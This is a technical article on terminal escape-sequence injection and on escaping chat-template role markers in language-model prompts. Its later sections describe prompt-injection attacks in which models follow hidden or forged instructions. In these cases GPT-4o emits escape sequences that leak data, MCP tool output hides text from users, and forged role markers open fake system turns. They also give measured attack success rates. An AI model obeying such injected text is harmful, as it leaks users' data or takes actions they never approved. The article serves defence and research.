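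Nguyen's team reported the flaw on 30 March 2026, and iTerm2's source code contained a fix the next day. The first stable release with the fix, 3.6.10, came out on 20 April, according to VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution*. Most users were therefore exposed for almost three weeks while the fix was public. During that time, Nguyen's team tried to rebuild the attack from the fix alone, again using AI, and produced a second version that works much like the first.

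Users who upgraded to 3.6.10 remained vulnerable to another echoback, which ii4gsp (2026) described on 21 November in *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection*. iTerm2 lets a program display a picture by giving the path of an image file. If iTerm2 can't load the file, it sends back an error message that includes the path. The vulnerable versions kept any line breaks in the path, and the shell took the text between them as commands. The flaw affected the default settings of versions 3.6.1 to 3.7.8, and version 3.7.9 fixes it.

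xterm's flaw of 2008 also involved a reply to a failed request that repeated the sender's words. iTerm2 did check whether it should trust the source of an operating system command before acting on it, as ii4gsp notes, but image requests use another family of sequences, for which its authors had left out the check. Every new feature that sends a reply needs the same care as the old ones, and a terminal with many features has many such replies.

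### Quotation marks, memory and frozen windows

A terminal can also pass the contents of a sequence to another program with its own control grammar. Leadbeater used Windows Terminal's command for recording the current folder to supply a name containing a quotation mark. Nothing happened until the user duplicated a tab running Linux. Windows Terminal then built a command line to open a new shell in the same folder. It didn't escape the quotation mark, so the rest of the name became part of the command. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw (CVE-2022-44702).

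The terminal's parser treats a quotation mark as data, and it handled this one correctly. The mark became dangerous only in the command line. There were similar mistakes in rxvt-unicode's command for setting a background picture and Kitty's command for showing a desktop notification.

Memory errors occur when the parser accepts a number or a length that its data structures can't hold. DEC's Sixel format describes pictures in printable characters and includes an instruction to repeat part of a picture a given number of times. xterm didn't check that number against the space available, so a very large one crashed it. Nick Black found the flaw (CVE-2022-24130), and xterm's maintainers have fixed it. A program that writes outside its memory usually crashes, but the error can sometimes let an attacker run code. OpenBSD's text console had a similar error in how it handled numeric parameters, in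 code from about 1998. The console is part of the operating system's kernel, so the error could crash the whole machine.

Legitimate commands can also overload a terminal. iTerm2 once ran out of memory when a sequence made it repeat a single letter two billion times. Gerzi found a worse case by accident while searching for flaws in PuTTY. He left a loop running that repeatedly changed the window's title, and returned to find Windows frozen except for the mouse pointer. He had to restart the computer.

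The cause was a Windows function for setting window titles, which slows the whole system if a program calls it continuously. PuTTY 0.75 and mintty 3.4.6 contain fixes, but the makers of ZOC, another emulator, declined to change it. Microsoft reproduced the problem but did not consider it urgent, saying that an attacker could trigger it only locally. Gerzi disagreed, because displaying a file on a remote server has the same effect.

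Leadbeater regards denial of service as mostly an inconvenience, because the user can usually recover quickly. Moore's paper gives a reason to take it more seriously, since an intruder can freeze the window where an administrator is watching the logs and hide what comes next.

### How the text arrives

Moore illustrated his paper with an invented administrator who keeps a web server's error log open in a terminal. An attacker requests a page whose "name" is an escape sequence, and Apache, the web server, writes the name to the log. The attacker doesn't need an account or password. Apache already cleaned its access log at the time but let escape characters into its error log. In the story, the sequence uses an Eterm feature that saved the window's contents to a file without any action from the administrator.

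The later cases follow the same pattern with different carriers:

- File names reach the terminal whenever a program lists a folder or unpacks an archive. OpenBSD's `tar` printed them raw in error messages until version 7.4.
- Commit messages reach it through `git log`. On Windows, git comes with `less` and mintty. A flaw in `less` let escape sequences through, and the echoback flaw in mintty did the rest, so reading a repository's history could run an attacker's command. Git itself had no flaw.
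- DNS records, which connect internet names to addresses, reach it through the Windows tool `nslookup`. Leadbeater reported that the tool often leaves special characters unescaped, and Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability.
- The names of running programs reach it through `top`, a system monitor. Its authors have fixed version 4, but many Linux systems still had version 3 at the time of the audit.

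Package managers, which download code that other people have published, are a newer route for untrusted text to reach a terminal. Before version 2.5.2, Hex, the package manager for the programming languages Elixir and Erlang, printed package descriptions, search results and error messages from the server without escaping control characters. According to an October 2026 record (CVE-2026-81856) in GCVE's *CWE-150*, anyone who could publish a package could forge the web addresses and commands that Hex suggested to developers, hide real output or write to the clipboard. Version 2.5.2 escapes these characters.

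The Hex flaw has a low severity score in the record, 2.3 out of 10. The attack doesn't run any code on its own, and the developer has to follow a forged link or paste a forged command. But developers normally use such a tool by following the suggestions on the screen.

Another record from 2026 concerns powerlevel10k, a theme for the Zsh shell that can show a project's version number in the prompt. Up to version 1.20.0, the theme copied that number from the project's settings file without removing control characters. Any escape sequences in it reached the terminal each time the shell displayed a prompt in the project's folder, so a user could trigger them just by entering the folder.

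Terminal emulators also include tools that display untrusted text. Linuxiac's *Kitty 0.51 Terminal Emulator Adds Docked Windows, New Shaders* (2026) reports that the November release protects Kitty's file picker against escape sequences in file names, archive contents and e-book metadata. In the same release, programs can no longer freeze the emulator by naming an endless system file as the window's logo.

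CWE-150 is the standard category for failures to neutralise escape, meta or control sequences. As of mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 156 vulnerabilities under it. This count is only a rough guide to how common terminal injection is, because the category also covers receivers other than terminals, and some terminal flaws are filed under other categories. NVD, for example, lists the iTerm2 flaw of April 2026 under CWE-829, which concerns functions from an untrusted source. Many of the flaws in Leadbeater's audit never received a CVE number.

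### Language models that write to the terminal

Many AI programs, especially coding assistants, now run in a terminal and print text written by a language model. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a 2024 Embrace The Red article by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows that this text needs escaping too. A week earlier, Leon Derczynski had described how language models can produce the escape character.

Rehberger built a small command-line program that sent a file to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the model's answer. When he asked for a summary of a file containing an attacker's instructions, the model followed them and put escape sequences in its answer, which made the terminal beep and display flashing, coloured text. In another test, text on a web page caused the same program to move the cursor and clear the screen.

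The remaining tests drew on the catalogue of terminal features that Leadbeater and others had compiled:

- The model's answer contained a link whose address included private data from the prompt. The terminal in the editor VS Code made it clickable, though it asked for confirmation before opening it.
- The answer wrote a command to the clipboard. Most terminals that Rehberger tried removed the final line break, so that pasting the command would not immediately run it, but some did not.
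- On a Mac, the answer made Apple's Terminal look up a machine name that contained data from the prompt. The data left the computer without a click.

These attacks combine prompt injection with escape-sequence injection. The model turns an instruction into a control sequence, which the terminal executes. The attacker's file need not contain control characters, because the model can generate them from a description in ordinary words. A program that cleans only the input won't stop such an attack. Rehberger therefore recommends treating the model's output as untrusted and encoding it just before it reaches the terminal.

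Rehberger also found that models can read control characters and repeat them. This makes the attack more reliable, since a model sometimes needs several attempts to produce the right characters on its own. Some chat systems can also run code for the model, and he used this feature in Google's Gemini to generate the characters reliably.

### Two receivers, two readings

A model and a terminal often receive the same text, and an attacker can exploit the difference in how they process it. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The model receives each tool's description and the text the tool returns when used, and a program running in a terminal may also show both to the user.

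The researchers wrote a tool that returned a dull description of the user's computers. In it they included a sentence saying that Windows machines had to download Python packages from a particular server, and they used a colour command to make that sentence white on a white background. The user saw a gap in the text, but the model read the sentence and later recommended the server, which in a real attack would have supplied malicious packages.

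| What the tool returns | What the user sees | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| a sentence in the background colour | a gap | the sentence |
| an instruction, then a command to move the cursor up, then harmless text | the harmless text | both texts |
| an instruction, then a command to clear the screen | whatever follows | everything |
| a link whose text and real address differ | the text | both addresses |

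The test used version 0.2.76 of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, which did not filter tool descriptions or output. The test does not show how later versions behave. Trail of Bits noted that other assistants could have the same weakness, depending on how they treat escape sequences. The colour trick depends on the user's settings, since white text is easy to see on a black background. The other methods in the table work with any colours.

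A user who reads a tool's output before trusting it is doing a security check on the text the terminal displays, but the model acts on a different version. The same mismatch occurred with the file name that contained a NUL. Trail of Bits recommends replacing every byte 27 with a harmless placeholder, on the grounds that all sequences modern terminals recognise begin with it. However, emulators that also obey the eight-bit control codes recognise some sequences that don't begin with byte 27.

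Replacing the escape characters would make the hidden instruction visible, so an attentive user could object to it. The model could still follow the instruction, because it was written in plain English and the escape sequence only hid it from the user.

The gap between the two readings matters most when a program asks for permission. AI agents often have to ask the user before they run a command or use a tool. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, displays these requests in the terminal. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes a flaw in them (CVE-2026-35651). OpenClaw included the tool's title in the request without removing all the control sequences. A malicious tool could therefore change what the user saw when deciding whether to approve it, and could falsify the permission log in the same way.

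The flaw affected OpenClaw versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 and was rated medium severity. OpenClaw already removed some escape sequences, but its filter did not recognise every form of control sequence. The fix widens the filter and cleans each title before any other part of the program uses it. The advisory's text lists 2026.3.25 as the first safe version, but its machine-readable data lists 2026.3.28, so the later version is the safer minimum.

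## Escaping text for a terminal and checking the result

A program can safely print untrusted text if it first changes every byte that the terminal might treat as part of a command. Programmers do this in four main ways, and the table shows what each one does to the red-text command (bytes 27 91 51 49 109).

| Method | What the user sees | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete control characters | `[31m` | colour, and any sign that something is missing | a mismatch, if the program goes on using the original text |
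| Show them in visible form | `^[[31m` | colour and tidy output | text-direction overrides |
| Allow only printable characters | `?[31m` or `[31m` | colour, plus tabs and line breaks unless the programmer exempts them | text-direction overrides, if the list covers all of Unicode |
| Neutralise the escape character alone | `^[[31m` | colour | backspaces, carriage returns and, on some terminals, C1 codes |

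Deleting escape sequences can mislead the user. MITRE, which maintains the CWE-150 category, gives the example of an application that removed the sequences from a file name before asking the user's permission to open the file. It kept them in the name it then used, so the user could approve one file and grant access to another.

Showing control characters in visible form avoids this problem because the reader can see that the text contains something odd. G-Research recommends escaping every control character except tabs and newlines. The exception for tabs matters because source code is hard to read when they are escaped. The page viewer `less` has this drawback with its `-U` option, which shows tabs visibly along with backspaces and other control characters.

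Allowing only a list of printable characters is stricter. An ASCII-only list removes Greek, Arabic and most accented letters, while one that covers all of Unicode may admit text-direction overrides. These invisible characters are meant for mixing scripts such as Hebrew and English on one line, but an attacker can use them to display text in a different order from the one a program reads. In the mailing-list thread *s/party/hack like it's 1999*, Felker (2015) thought the risk was low because most terminals he had used handled these characters badly, but warned that this could change.

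Neutralising only byte 27 stops most of the attacks on terminals and leaves the text almost untouched. It doesn't stop the script that seemed to print "good" but printed "evil", because that script needed only backspaces.

### The red-text command under `cat -v`

With the option `-v`, the Unix command `cat` shows control characters in caret notation:

1. `cat` reads byte 27, a control character. It writes a caret (94) and then the character whose code is 64 higher, which is `[` (91).
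2. The other four bytes are printable, so `cat` copies them.
3. The terminal receives 94 91 91 51 49 109 and prints six visible characters, `^[[31m`.

The terminal's parser never leaves the ground state, because only a control character could take it out. There is nothing left to obey.

`cat -v` keeps tabs and line feeds. It marks bytes above 127 with `M-`, which neutralises the C1 codes but turns the Polish letter ś into `M-EM-^[`. It doesn't escape the caret, so the visible characters `^[` and an actual escape character produce the same output. Both are safe for the terminal, but another program couldn't recover the original text from the output. The terminal driver that doubled every 255 byte avoided this ambiguity.

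### Program or terminal?

Programmers have argued for years about who should escape text sent to a terminal, often on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Solar Designer (2017) began one long thread, *terminal emulators' processing of escape sequences*, by describing a stress test that sent each terminal about 440,000 sequences, many with huge or negative numbers. The emulator rxvt crashed, and Terminology locked up. Many of the terminals that kept running entered stray text at the shell prompt.

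Robert Święcki then pointed out that rxvt answered one query with a reply that ended in a line feed, so the shell ran the reply as a command. The related emulator rxvt-unicode did the same. Its maintainer, Marc Lehmann (2017), responded that this was a security issue "the same way blindly feeding unknown commands to your shell is". He blamed whatever had sent the text, since the protocol between programs and terminals was never a strong barrier.

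Solar Designer agreed that each program should filter what it prints, but said this often fails. Many programmers don't bother, and others let the eight-bit codes through. Users display untrusted files with `cat`. Someone querying untrusted data from a database's command line may have no practical way to filter the results. He therefore wanted terminals to disable their riskiest sequences by default as a second layer of defence. Lehmann had first answered without the details, and the patch that came with the complaint concerned something else. Once he had the details, he agreed to disable the reply, at least in rxvt-unicode's default secure mode. In 2021, an rxvt-unicode reply containing a line feed still received a CVE number (CVE-2021-33477).

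Neither layer is enough alone. In an earlier thread, Solar Designer (2015) argued against relying on terminals that have no dangerous features, because their parsers still have bugs. Someone had just reported that displaying certain files on FreeBSD's text console crashed the system. A program that filters its output keeps such input away from the parser.

Felker found a case that no program can prevent by filtering its own output:

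1. One program prints ©, which UTF-8 writes as bytes 194 169. Another prints Û (195 155) followed by `1m`. Both texts are harmless.
2. Terminals don't keep the output of different programs apart, so the 194 can land between the 195 and the 155.
3. The terminal discards the incomplete 195 and decodes 194 155 as a C1 code that opens a control sequence.
4. It reads `1m` as the rest of the command and switches to bold text.

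Bold text is harmless, but neither program sent the command for it. Felker recommended that terminals ignore all C1 codes, since he knew of no software that used them.

Andy Lutomirski (2015) asked why anyone accepted terminals typing anything in response to what they display. Programs rely on some of these replies, for instance to find the cursor's position, but terminals could at least keep the sender's text and line breaks out of them. A database can avoid injection by accepting a query and its values separately, in a parameterised query, but a terminal receives text and control sequences in a single stream.

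Roman Fiedler (2017) thought that users also have some responsibility, and that people working on important systems should view untrusted data only through a filter or in a hex viewer. The developers of curl, a download tool, also leave the choice to the user. They list terminal output among curl's *Known Risks*, point out that escape sequences often serve good purposes, and advise users to save a file and then open it in a safer viewer. This works for people who know about the danger, but Fiedler's own examples included updating a system's packages, which few users would think of as displaying untrusted text.

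### Git's filter, and which sequences to allow

The same argument arose over Git, the version-control system, in 2025. When a user copies a project from a server, Git prints the server's messages after the word "remote:". NVD's *CVE-2024-52005 Detail* describes how a malicious server can use escape sequences in those messages to mislead the user. Johannes Schindelin's *Sanitize sideband channel messages* (2025) proposed that Git filter the messages.

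Some reviewers wanted to leave the problem to terminal makers. Schindelin objected that a terminal can't distinguish the control characters that Git itself generates from those it only passes on. This is a strong reason to filter in the program, because only the program can track where each piece of text came from.

brian m. carlson (2025), another Git developer, replied that the same trouble could come from `curl`, `cat` or a login to an untrusted server, so the terminal was the best place to fix it. carlson also believed that title reporting was the only feature that could put text on the user's input line. Leadbeater's audit had already described several others. A more practical objection was that servers often run build tools when they receive code, and that a tool such as Rust's Cargo redraws its progress line with sequences the filter would break.

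Schindelin compromised by letting colour through. Git would pass any sequence made up of an escape character, `[`, digits and semicolons, and a final `m`. It would also keep tabs and line feeds, and show every other ASCII control character in caret notation. He thought colour was very unlikely to help an attacker hide anything important, but in the same year Trail of Bits hid a sentence from users by printing it as white text on a white background.

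The first version of the patch also had a small arithmetic error. It produced each visible character by adding 64 to the control character's code, which works for codes 0 to 31 but turns DEL (127) into 191 instead of 63, the code for a question mark.

Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano (2026), objected that no developer can list every harmless sequence that users want, and that users whose sequence isn't on the list would probably turn the whole filter off. He preferred to block only the sequences known to be dangerous. MITRE instead recommends accepting only known good input, because a list of bad input is likely to miss something. MITRE has the better case for terminals, since emulators keep adding commands. But Hamano is right that a filter doesn't protect users who turn it off, and letting users make exceptions for particular servers would partly address his concern.

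In February 2026, Schindelin, signing as Dscho (2026), suggested leaving the filter off in Git 2.x and turning it on in Git 3.0. The version Hamano posted in March followed that plan and included settings for individual servers.

### tmux, screen and mosh

A user can also put `tmux` or `screen`, which run several sessions in one window, between a program and the real terminal. Each acts as a terminal for the programs inside it, interprets their output and draws the result on the real terminal. Its parser therefore processes any hostile sequence first.

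`screen` has a sequence that passes its contents through to the real terminal, so an attacker can use it to bypass `screen`. `tmux` has one too, but it has been off by default since version 3.3. Felker described another gap. If a user sets `screen` or `tmux` to ignore C1 codes, the program treats them as printable and passes them to the outer terminal, which may execute them.

`mosh`, a remote login program, isolates the user's terminal more completely. It runs a terminal emulator on the server and sends only the changes to the screen, so the user's terminal never receives the original sequences. In the 2017 stress test, `mosh` kept running while `screen` used all of the processor's time. That was one test of one kind of input, but `screen` did badly even though Fiedler considered removing control sequences one of `screen`'s main purposes.

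None of the three stops a deception that relies only on what the screen shows. They all reproduce overwritten text and white-on-white sentences faithfully, as a terminal should.

A container, which limits the files and programs that software can reach, helps even less. *Terminal Emulator Security*, a blog post prompted by Leadbeater's audit, explains that the emulator controls the shell, so an attacker who takes over the emulator gets the access the shell needs to be useful. A container makes sense for a window that connects to one hostile machine and closes when the connection ends, but the post identifies no good option for an administrator who needs privileged access to read hostile logs.

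### Three filters that failed

OSV's *CVE-2022-46387* (2023) records that the window titles ConEmu reported could contain control characters. The first fix removed some of them but left Ctrl-O. Many shells use a line editor in which Ctrl-O runs the current line and fetches the next one from the history. Cmder, a package that includes ConEmu, enabled that key by default, so an attacker could still run a command without the user's help.

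The failure has its own CVE number, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2023-39150 Detail*. Leadbeater, publishing as dgl (2023), lists the release of 24 July 2023 as fixed. Because ConEmu's developer kept title reporting, even that version could place an attacker's text at the prompt, though the user had to press Enter to run it. The developer had blocked some characters, but not everything the line editor treats as a command.

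The flaw in `less` arose because it and most terminals used different rules for where a link ends. With the option `-R`, `less` lets colours and links through and filters other sequences. It recognised only the bell and the string terminator as the end of a link. Most terminals also end the link at an escape followed by any other character, as the VT100's parsing rules require. `less` could therefore treat bytes as part of a web address while the terminal was already executing them.

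The demonstration file in *CVE-2022-46663* (Leadbeater, 2023) used this gap to query the terminal for its name and version. `less` read the reply as keystrokes. One character made it scroll up and another made it scroll down, which redisplayed the file and resent the query in an endless loop. The flaw affected every `less` release from version 566 to 608, the newest at the time, although the program's author had already corrected the source code.

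rxvt-unicode's mistake was in a feature for setting the window's background, which Leadbeater (2022), in *CVE-2022-4170*, traced to faulty quoting. The terminal turned text from an escape sequence into a small program in the language Perl and ran it. To keep the text as data, it placed a NUL on each side as a quotation mark and removed any NULs from the text itself.

That should have made it impossible to forge the closing mark. But inside such a quotation, a backslash makes Perl treat the quotation mark after it as an ordinary character. If a piece of text ended in a backslash, Perl read the closing NUL as part of the text and continued to the next NUL, which was meant to open the following piece. That piece was then outside the quotation, and Perl ran it as code.

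The flaw affected versions 9.25 and 9.26 when the user had turned on certain options, such as a transparent window. The fix escapes the backslash and every other special character. Version 9.30 was safe only because a wrong number elsewhere in the code stopped the feature from working. Leadbeater suggested that cautious users remove the feature so that no untrusted text reaches Perl's evaluator.

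### Decoding first, and cleaning a model's output

Text often arrives encoded, and checking it before decoding may miss characters that the terminal will receive. A web address, for example, can contain the escape character as `%1b`, which is three printable characters. If a program checks the address, decodes it and then prints it, the escape character (byte 27) reaches the terminal unchecked. Fiedler described a case like this in Debian's package tool `apt-get`, where a redirect to an address with encoded control characters changed the title of the user's terminal.

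MITRE advises programmers to decode text before they check it and never to decode the same text twice, because a second decoding can bring back what the check was meant to exclude. In a web address, for example, `%25` stands for the percent sign, so `%251b` decodes to `%1b`. That passes a check for the escape character, but decoding it again produces that character.

The same order matters for UTF-8. A filter that removes every byte between 128 and 159 would damage the letter ś, whose second byte is 155. Felker advises first turning the bytes into characters, following the user's language settings, and then testing whether each character is printable.

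On 30 April 2026, MITRE added advice about language models to CWE-150, after suggestions from Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA. MITRE recommends that programs neutralise or remove escape codes in a model's output before it reaches a terminal, for instance by allowing only printable characters and chosen whitespace. It rates this measure as highly effective. Its examples of acceptable whitespace include the carriage return, which is a poor choice because it lets later text overwrite the start of the line.

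MITRE also suggests removing escape codes from a model's token vocabulary, but rates this as having limited effect because the model might still assemble a code from several other tokens. The output filter doesn't depend on how the model produced a character.

### Four conditions for escaping to work

These cases suggest four conditions. If any of them fails, an attacker may be able to get a command past the filter.

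1. *A fixed rule identifies every command.* The escaper can then cover all of them without guessing. Terminals come close, because a command must begin with a control character, although they differ over C1 codes. ConEmu's first fix failed here, since it worked from an incomplete list of the line editor's commands.
2. *Every command character has a harmless written form.* Caret notation provides one for a terminal. Where there is no such form, a program can only delete the character or refuse the text.
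3. *The escaper and the receiver parse the text alike.* `less` and the terminal did not agree on the end of a link, and rxvt-unicode overlooked the backslash in Perl's rules for quotations.
4. *Nothing later undoes the escaping or interprets the text again.* A second decoding breaks this condition. So does a terminal that hands a title or a folder name to another program with commands of its own, and so does a stray byte from a second program, as in Felker's example.

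A program that prints plain text to a terminal can meet the first three conditions by replacing every control character, including C1 codes, with a visible representation. The fourth depends on the rest of the system, so a programmer can't verify it by checking the filter alone. Allowing colours or links makes the third condition harder to meet, because the filter has to find the end of each sequence exactly where the terminal does.

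### A checklist for judging a filter

- Does the filter run last, after all decoding and, in an AI tool, after the model has written its answer?
- What happens to each of the 32 control characters, DEL and the C1 codes, both as single bytes and in UTF-8? Inspect the output as numbers in a hex viewer, because a terminal may hide the failure.
- Does the program also filter file names, error messages and other text that arrives alongside the main content?
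- If some sequences may pass, does the filter end each one where the user's terminal does, even when the sequence is malformed?
- Does the program act on the same text that it showed to the user?
- Does the terminal, or anything after it, pass part of the text to a shell or another interpreter?

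## Escaping the role markers of a chat prompt

Most of a prompt is free text, but the markers that separate its messages follow a fixed grammar, and software can escape them. A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the user's messages, "assistant" for the model's replies, and often "tool" for tool output. A language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, so the application has to join the messages first.

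The *chat template* is the format for joining them. It puts a *role marker* at the start of each message to show who is speaking, and usually another marker at the end. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind the best-known site for sharing models, shows the steps for a short exchange:

1. The template writes a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the message itself and a marker that closes the turn.
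2. It does the same for each later message, with the right role.
3. It opens a turn for the assistant and leaves it open. The model continues from there, so whatever it writes becomes the reply. Without this step, some models may go on writing the user's message instead.

Chat templates differ between models. For example, two chat models built from Mistral-7B use different role markers, and each would perform far worse with the other's markers.

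### One reserved token or six ordinary ones

In most recent templates the markers are *reserved tokens*, which are kept for the template and which ordinary text should not be able to produce. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and looks up their numbers. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, has 151,643 ordinary tokens, and its markers have higher numbers. The number alone identifies a marker, much as a number below 32 identifies a control character in ASCII.

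But each marker also has a written form, typically a word or two in angle brackets, and tokenizers normally convert that written form into the reserved token wherever they find it. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The characters of the marker that opens the assistant's turn can reach the model in two ways:

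| How the tokenizer treats the characters | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| as a marker | 32001 |
| as ordinary text | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

If the tokenizer treats the characters that spell a role marker as a real marker even inside a message, a stranger can type them into an email or a web page to close the current turn and open a new one in the developer's name. The model receives the same token number that the template would have produced, so nothing in its input distinguishes the forged marker from a genuine one.

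OpenAI (2023) described this risk in its note on ChatML, the chat format of the early ChatGPT models. The note shows the same conversation first as a list, which stores each marker as a separate item labelled as a token and the messages as ordinary strings, and then as a single string containing both markers and messages. OpenAI called the single string the "unsafe raw string" format, because users could inject markers by typing them, and compared the problem to SQL injection. The list works like a parameterised query, since text inside a message cannot become a marker.

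OpenAI also hoped that showing the model the source of each piece of text would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". Software can stop a stranger from forging a marker, but solving injections also requires the model to give the developer's instructions more weight than the stranger's. OpenAI acknowledged in the same note that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, so the models were influenced much more by examples in the user's messages.

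According to a post on OpenAI's forum, *What are the plans with ChatML in the future?*, the note disappeared from the company's Python repository after version 1.0. OpenAI later published another format, Harmony, for its gpt-oss models.

### Refusing, reserving and re-encoding

One way to handle marker text from strangers is to reject it. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when it finds such text. According to a comment in the code, which GeneNetwork keeps a copy of, it does this because the tokens could trick a model.

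Rejecting input that contains role markers is safe but blocks legitimate text. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop asked for help on the forum of the software company Sourcegraph after its tool rejected files in a project for learning about language models because they contained a marker. The reply was that the tool did this by design, to prevent prompt injection. Another post suggested replacing the markers with safe words, as HTML escaping does.

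The first tokenizer from Mistral, a French AI company, encoded its role markers as ordinary text, so users could type them. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that in later versions the markers exist only as numbers, which the software inserts between the encoded messages. The spellings in Mistral's documentation are only for human readers.

That protection depends on which tokenizer a developer loads. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with the tokenizer published alongside it and found that typed markers did become reserved tokens.

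For other models, the usual remedy is `split_special_tokens`, a setting Hugging Face added to its software in August 2023. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents it as off by default. When a developer turns it on for a message, the tokenizer encodes a marker's text as several ordinary tokens.

This setting is the closest counterpart to escaping on a terminal. It replaces the code that acts as a command with harmless ones, as `cat -v` does, but it avoids the loss of information in `cat -v` because the ordinary tokens still decode to exactly the characters the stranger wrote.

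Yang and colleagues tested the benefit of escaping role markers with 200 questions that asked models to copy a block of text containing markers, name its first marker, count the markers or black them out. Five models averaged 8.5% correct when the markers were left as reserved tokens, partly because a model that copies a closing marker ends its own turn. Deleting the markers beforehand lowered the average to 2.2%, while replacing them with a placeholder raised it to 23.0% and encoding them as ordinary text raised it to 59.9%.

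Developers can't assume that their software does this for them. Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenizers and found that all of them converted typed markers into reserved tokens by default, and that 99.6% also did so through Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template. Willison had hoped that this function would handle the problem, but wanted confirmation.

### What escaping does to the attack

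The best measurement of this defence comes from *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper used InjecAgent, a published set of tests in which an AI agent working on a user's task reads a tool's response containing a stranger's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool the stranger named. The researchers took 400 cases in which the instruction asks for a harmful action ("direct harm") and 400 in which it asks for the user's private data ("data stealing").

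In each case the stranger controlled one tool response and nothing else. The forged text closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn containing the instruction and then opened a new user turn. The researchers compared four versions:

- With *reserved* markers, the tokenizer converted the typed markers as it does by default.
- With *escaped* markers, the same characters reached the model as ordinary tokens.
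- In the *control*, the markers stayed reserved, but the researchers broke ordinary words elsewhere in the tool response into smaller pieces until the prompt was as long as the escaped one.
- In the *plain* version, words such as "System" took the place of the markers.

The first three versions decode to identical bytes. The control is needed because escaping adds 7 to 33 tokens, and an unusual sequence of tokens can itself change a model's behaviour. Subtracting the escaped rate from the control's rate isolates the effect of the reserved tokens. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model carried out the injected instruction, averaged over three to five runs.

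| Model and type of attack | Plain | Escaped | Control | Reserved | Control minus escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
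| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

Adding tokens made almost no difference, since the control stayed within 1.7 points of the reserved version in every row. Escaping lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, although the prompt looked the same to a human reader. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the success rate of direct-harm attacks by 8 points and had no measurable effect on data-stealing attacks.

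On the three model families where escaping helped most, between 11% and 49% of the attacks still succeeded. The remaining risk is somewhat higher, because an attacker can also leave the markers out, which worked better than using escaped markers on Llama and Seed-OSS. Against an attacker who always picks the better option, escaping lowers the success rate by about 46 percentage points on Llama and 54 or 19 on Seed-OSS, depending on the type of attack. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows about the defence can also search for substitute markers, and these searches recovered most of the lost success in these tests.

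The researchers traced the effect to the vector, a list of numbers learned in training, that a model uses to represent each token. On Llama, they left the prompt unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions. The direct-harm attack still succeeded in 96.1% of cases when they used the vector of a different reserved token, and in 58.4% when they used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

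Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn this during the training that turns a base model into a chat model, when reserved markers appear only at real boundaries between messages. The vector can then come to signal a new turn, even when the marker is forged. Their comparison of three base models with the chat models built from them supports this explanation. In each pair, the chat model favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers were reserved, while none of the base models did.

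InjecAgent checks only the model's next step. AgentDojo, another published benchmark, lets the agent finish its work and then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. On 409 pairs of tasks and attacks, escaping lowered the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B, compared with the control. In a set of banking tasks, the rate on Llama fell from 22.5% to 6.7%. These reductions are smaller in percentage points than those on InjecAgent, but the attacks also succeeded much less often to begin with.

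Escaping has little effect on normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 injection-free tool outputs from AgentDojo on the three models checked. Agents completed 69.0% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

All of this applies to models that people run on their own servers, where they control the tokenizer. A customer of a hosted model usually can't see how the provider encodes a message.

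### Why Qwen3-8B still followed the forged turn

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this reasoning off, the escaped attack's success rate on direct harm fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate for the versions with reserved markers rose slightly, so the gap grew from 8 points to 50. With reasoning on, the model apparently recognized from the spelling that the text imitated a new turn, and then treated it as one.

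A second test also suggests that the spelling matters. The researchers capitalised the first letter of each escaped marker, which left its length and token count unchanged. Success dropped by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 points on each of the other models. Escaping protects a model less if the model can recognise a marker from its spelling, because escaping deliberately keeps the text readable.

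Xinhao Deng and colleagues had compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B earlier in 2026 and found no effect. When they split each marker into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool went from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that result almost exactly, but when they counted successful attacks instead, the same split lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points. The earlier measure started at its maximum and covered only cases in which the attack already worked, so it could hardly show a change.

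Splitting a marker into characters protected Qwen3-8B far better than the standard encoding did. On Llama, however, the attack's success rate was about 11 points higher with splitting than with the standard encoding.

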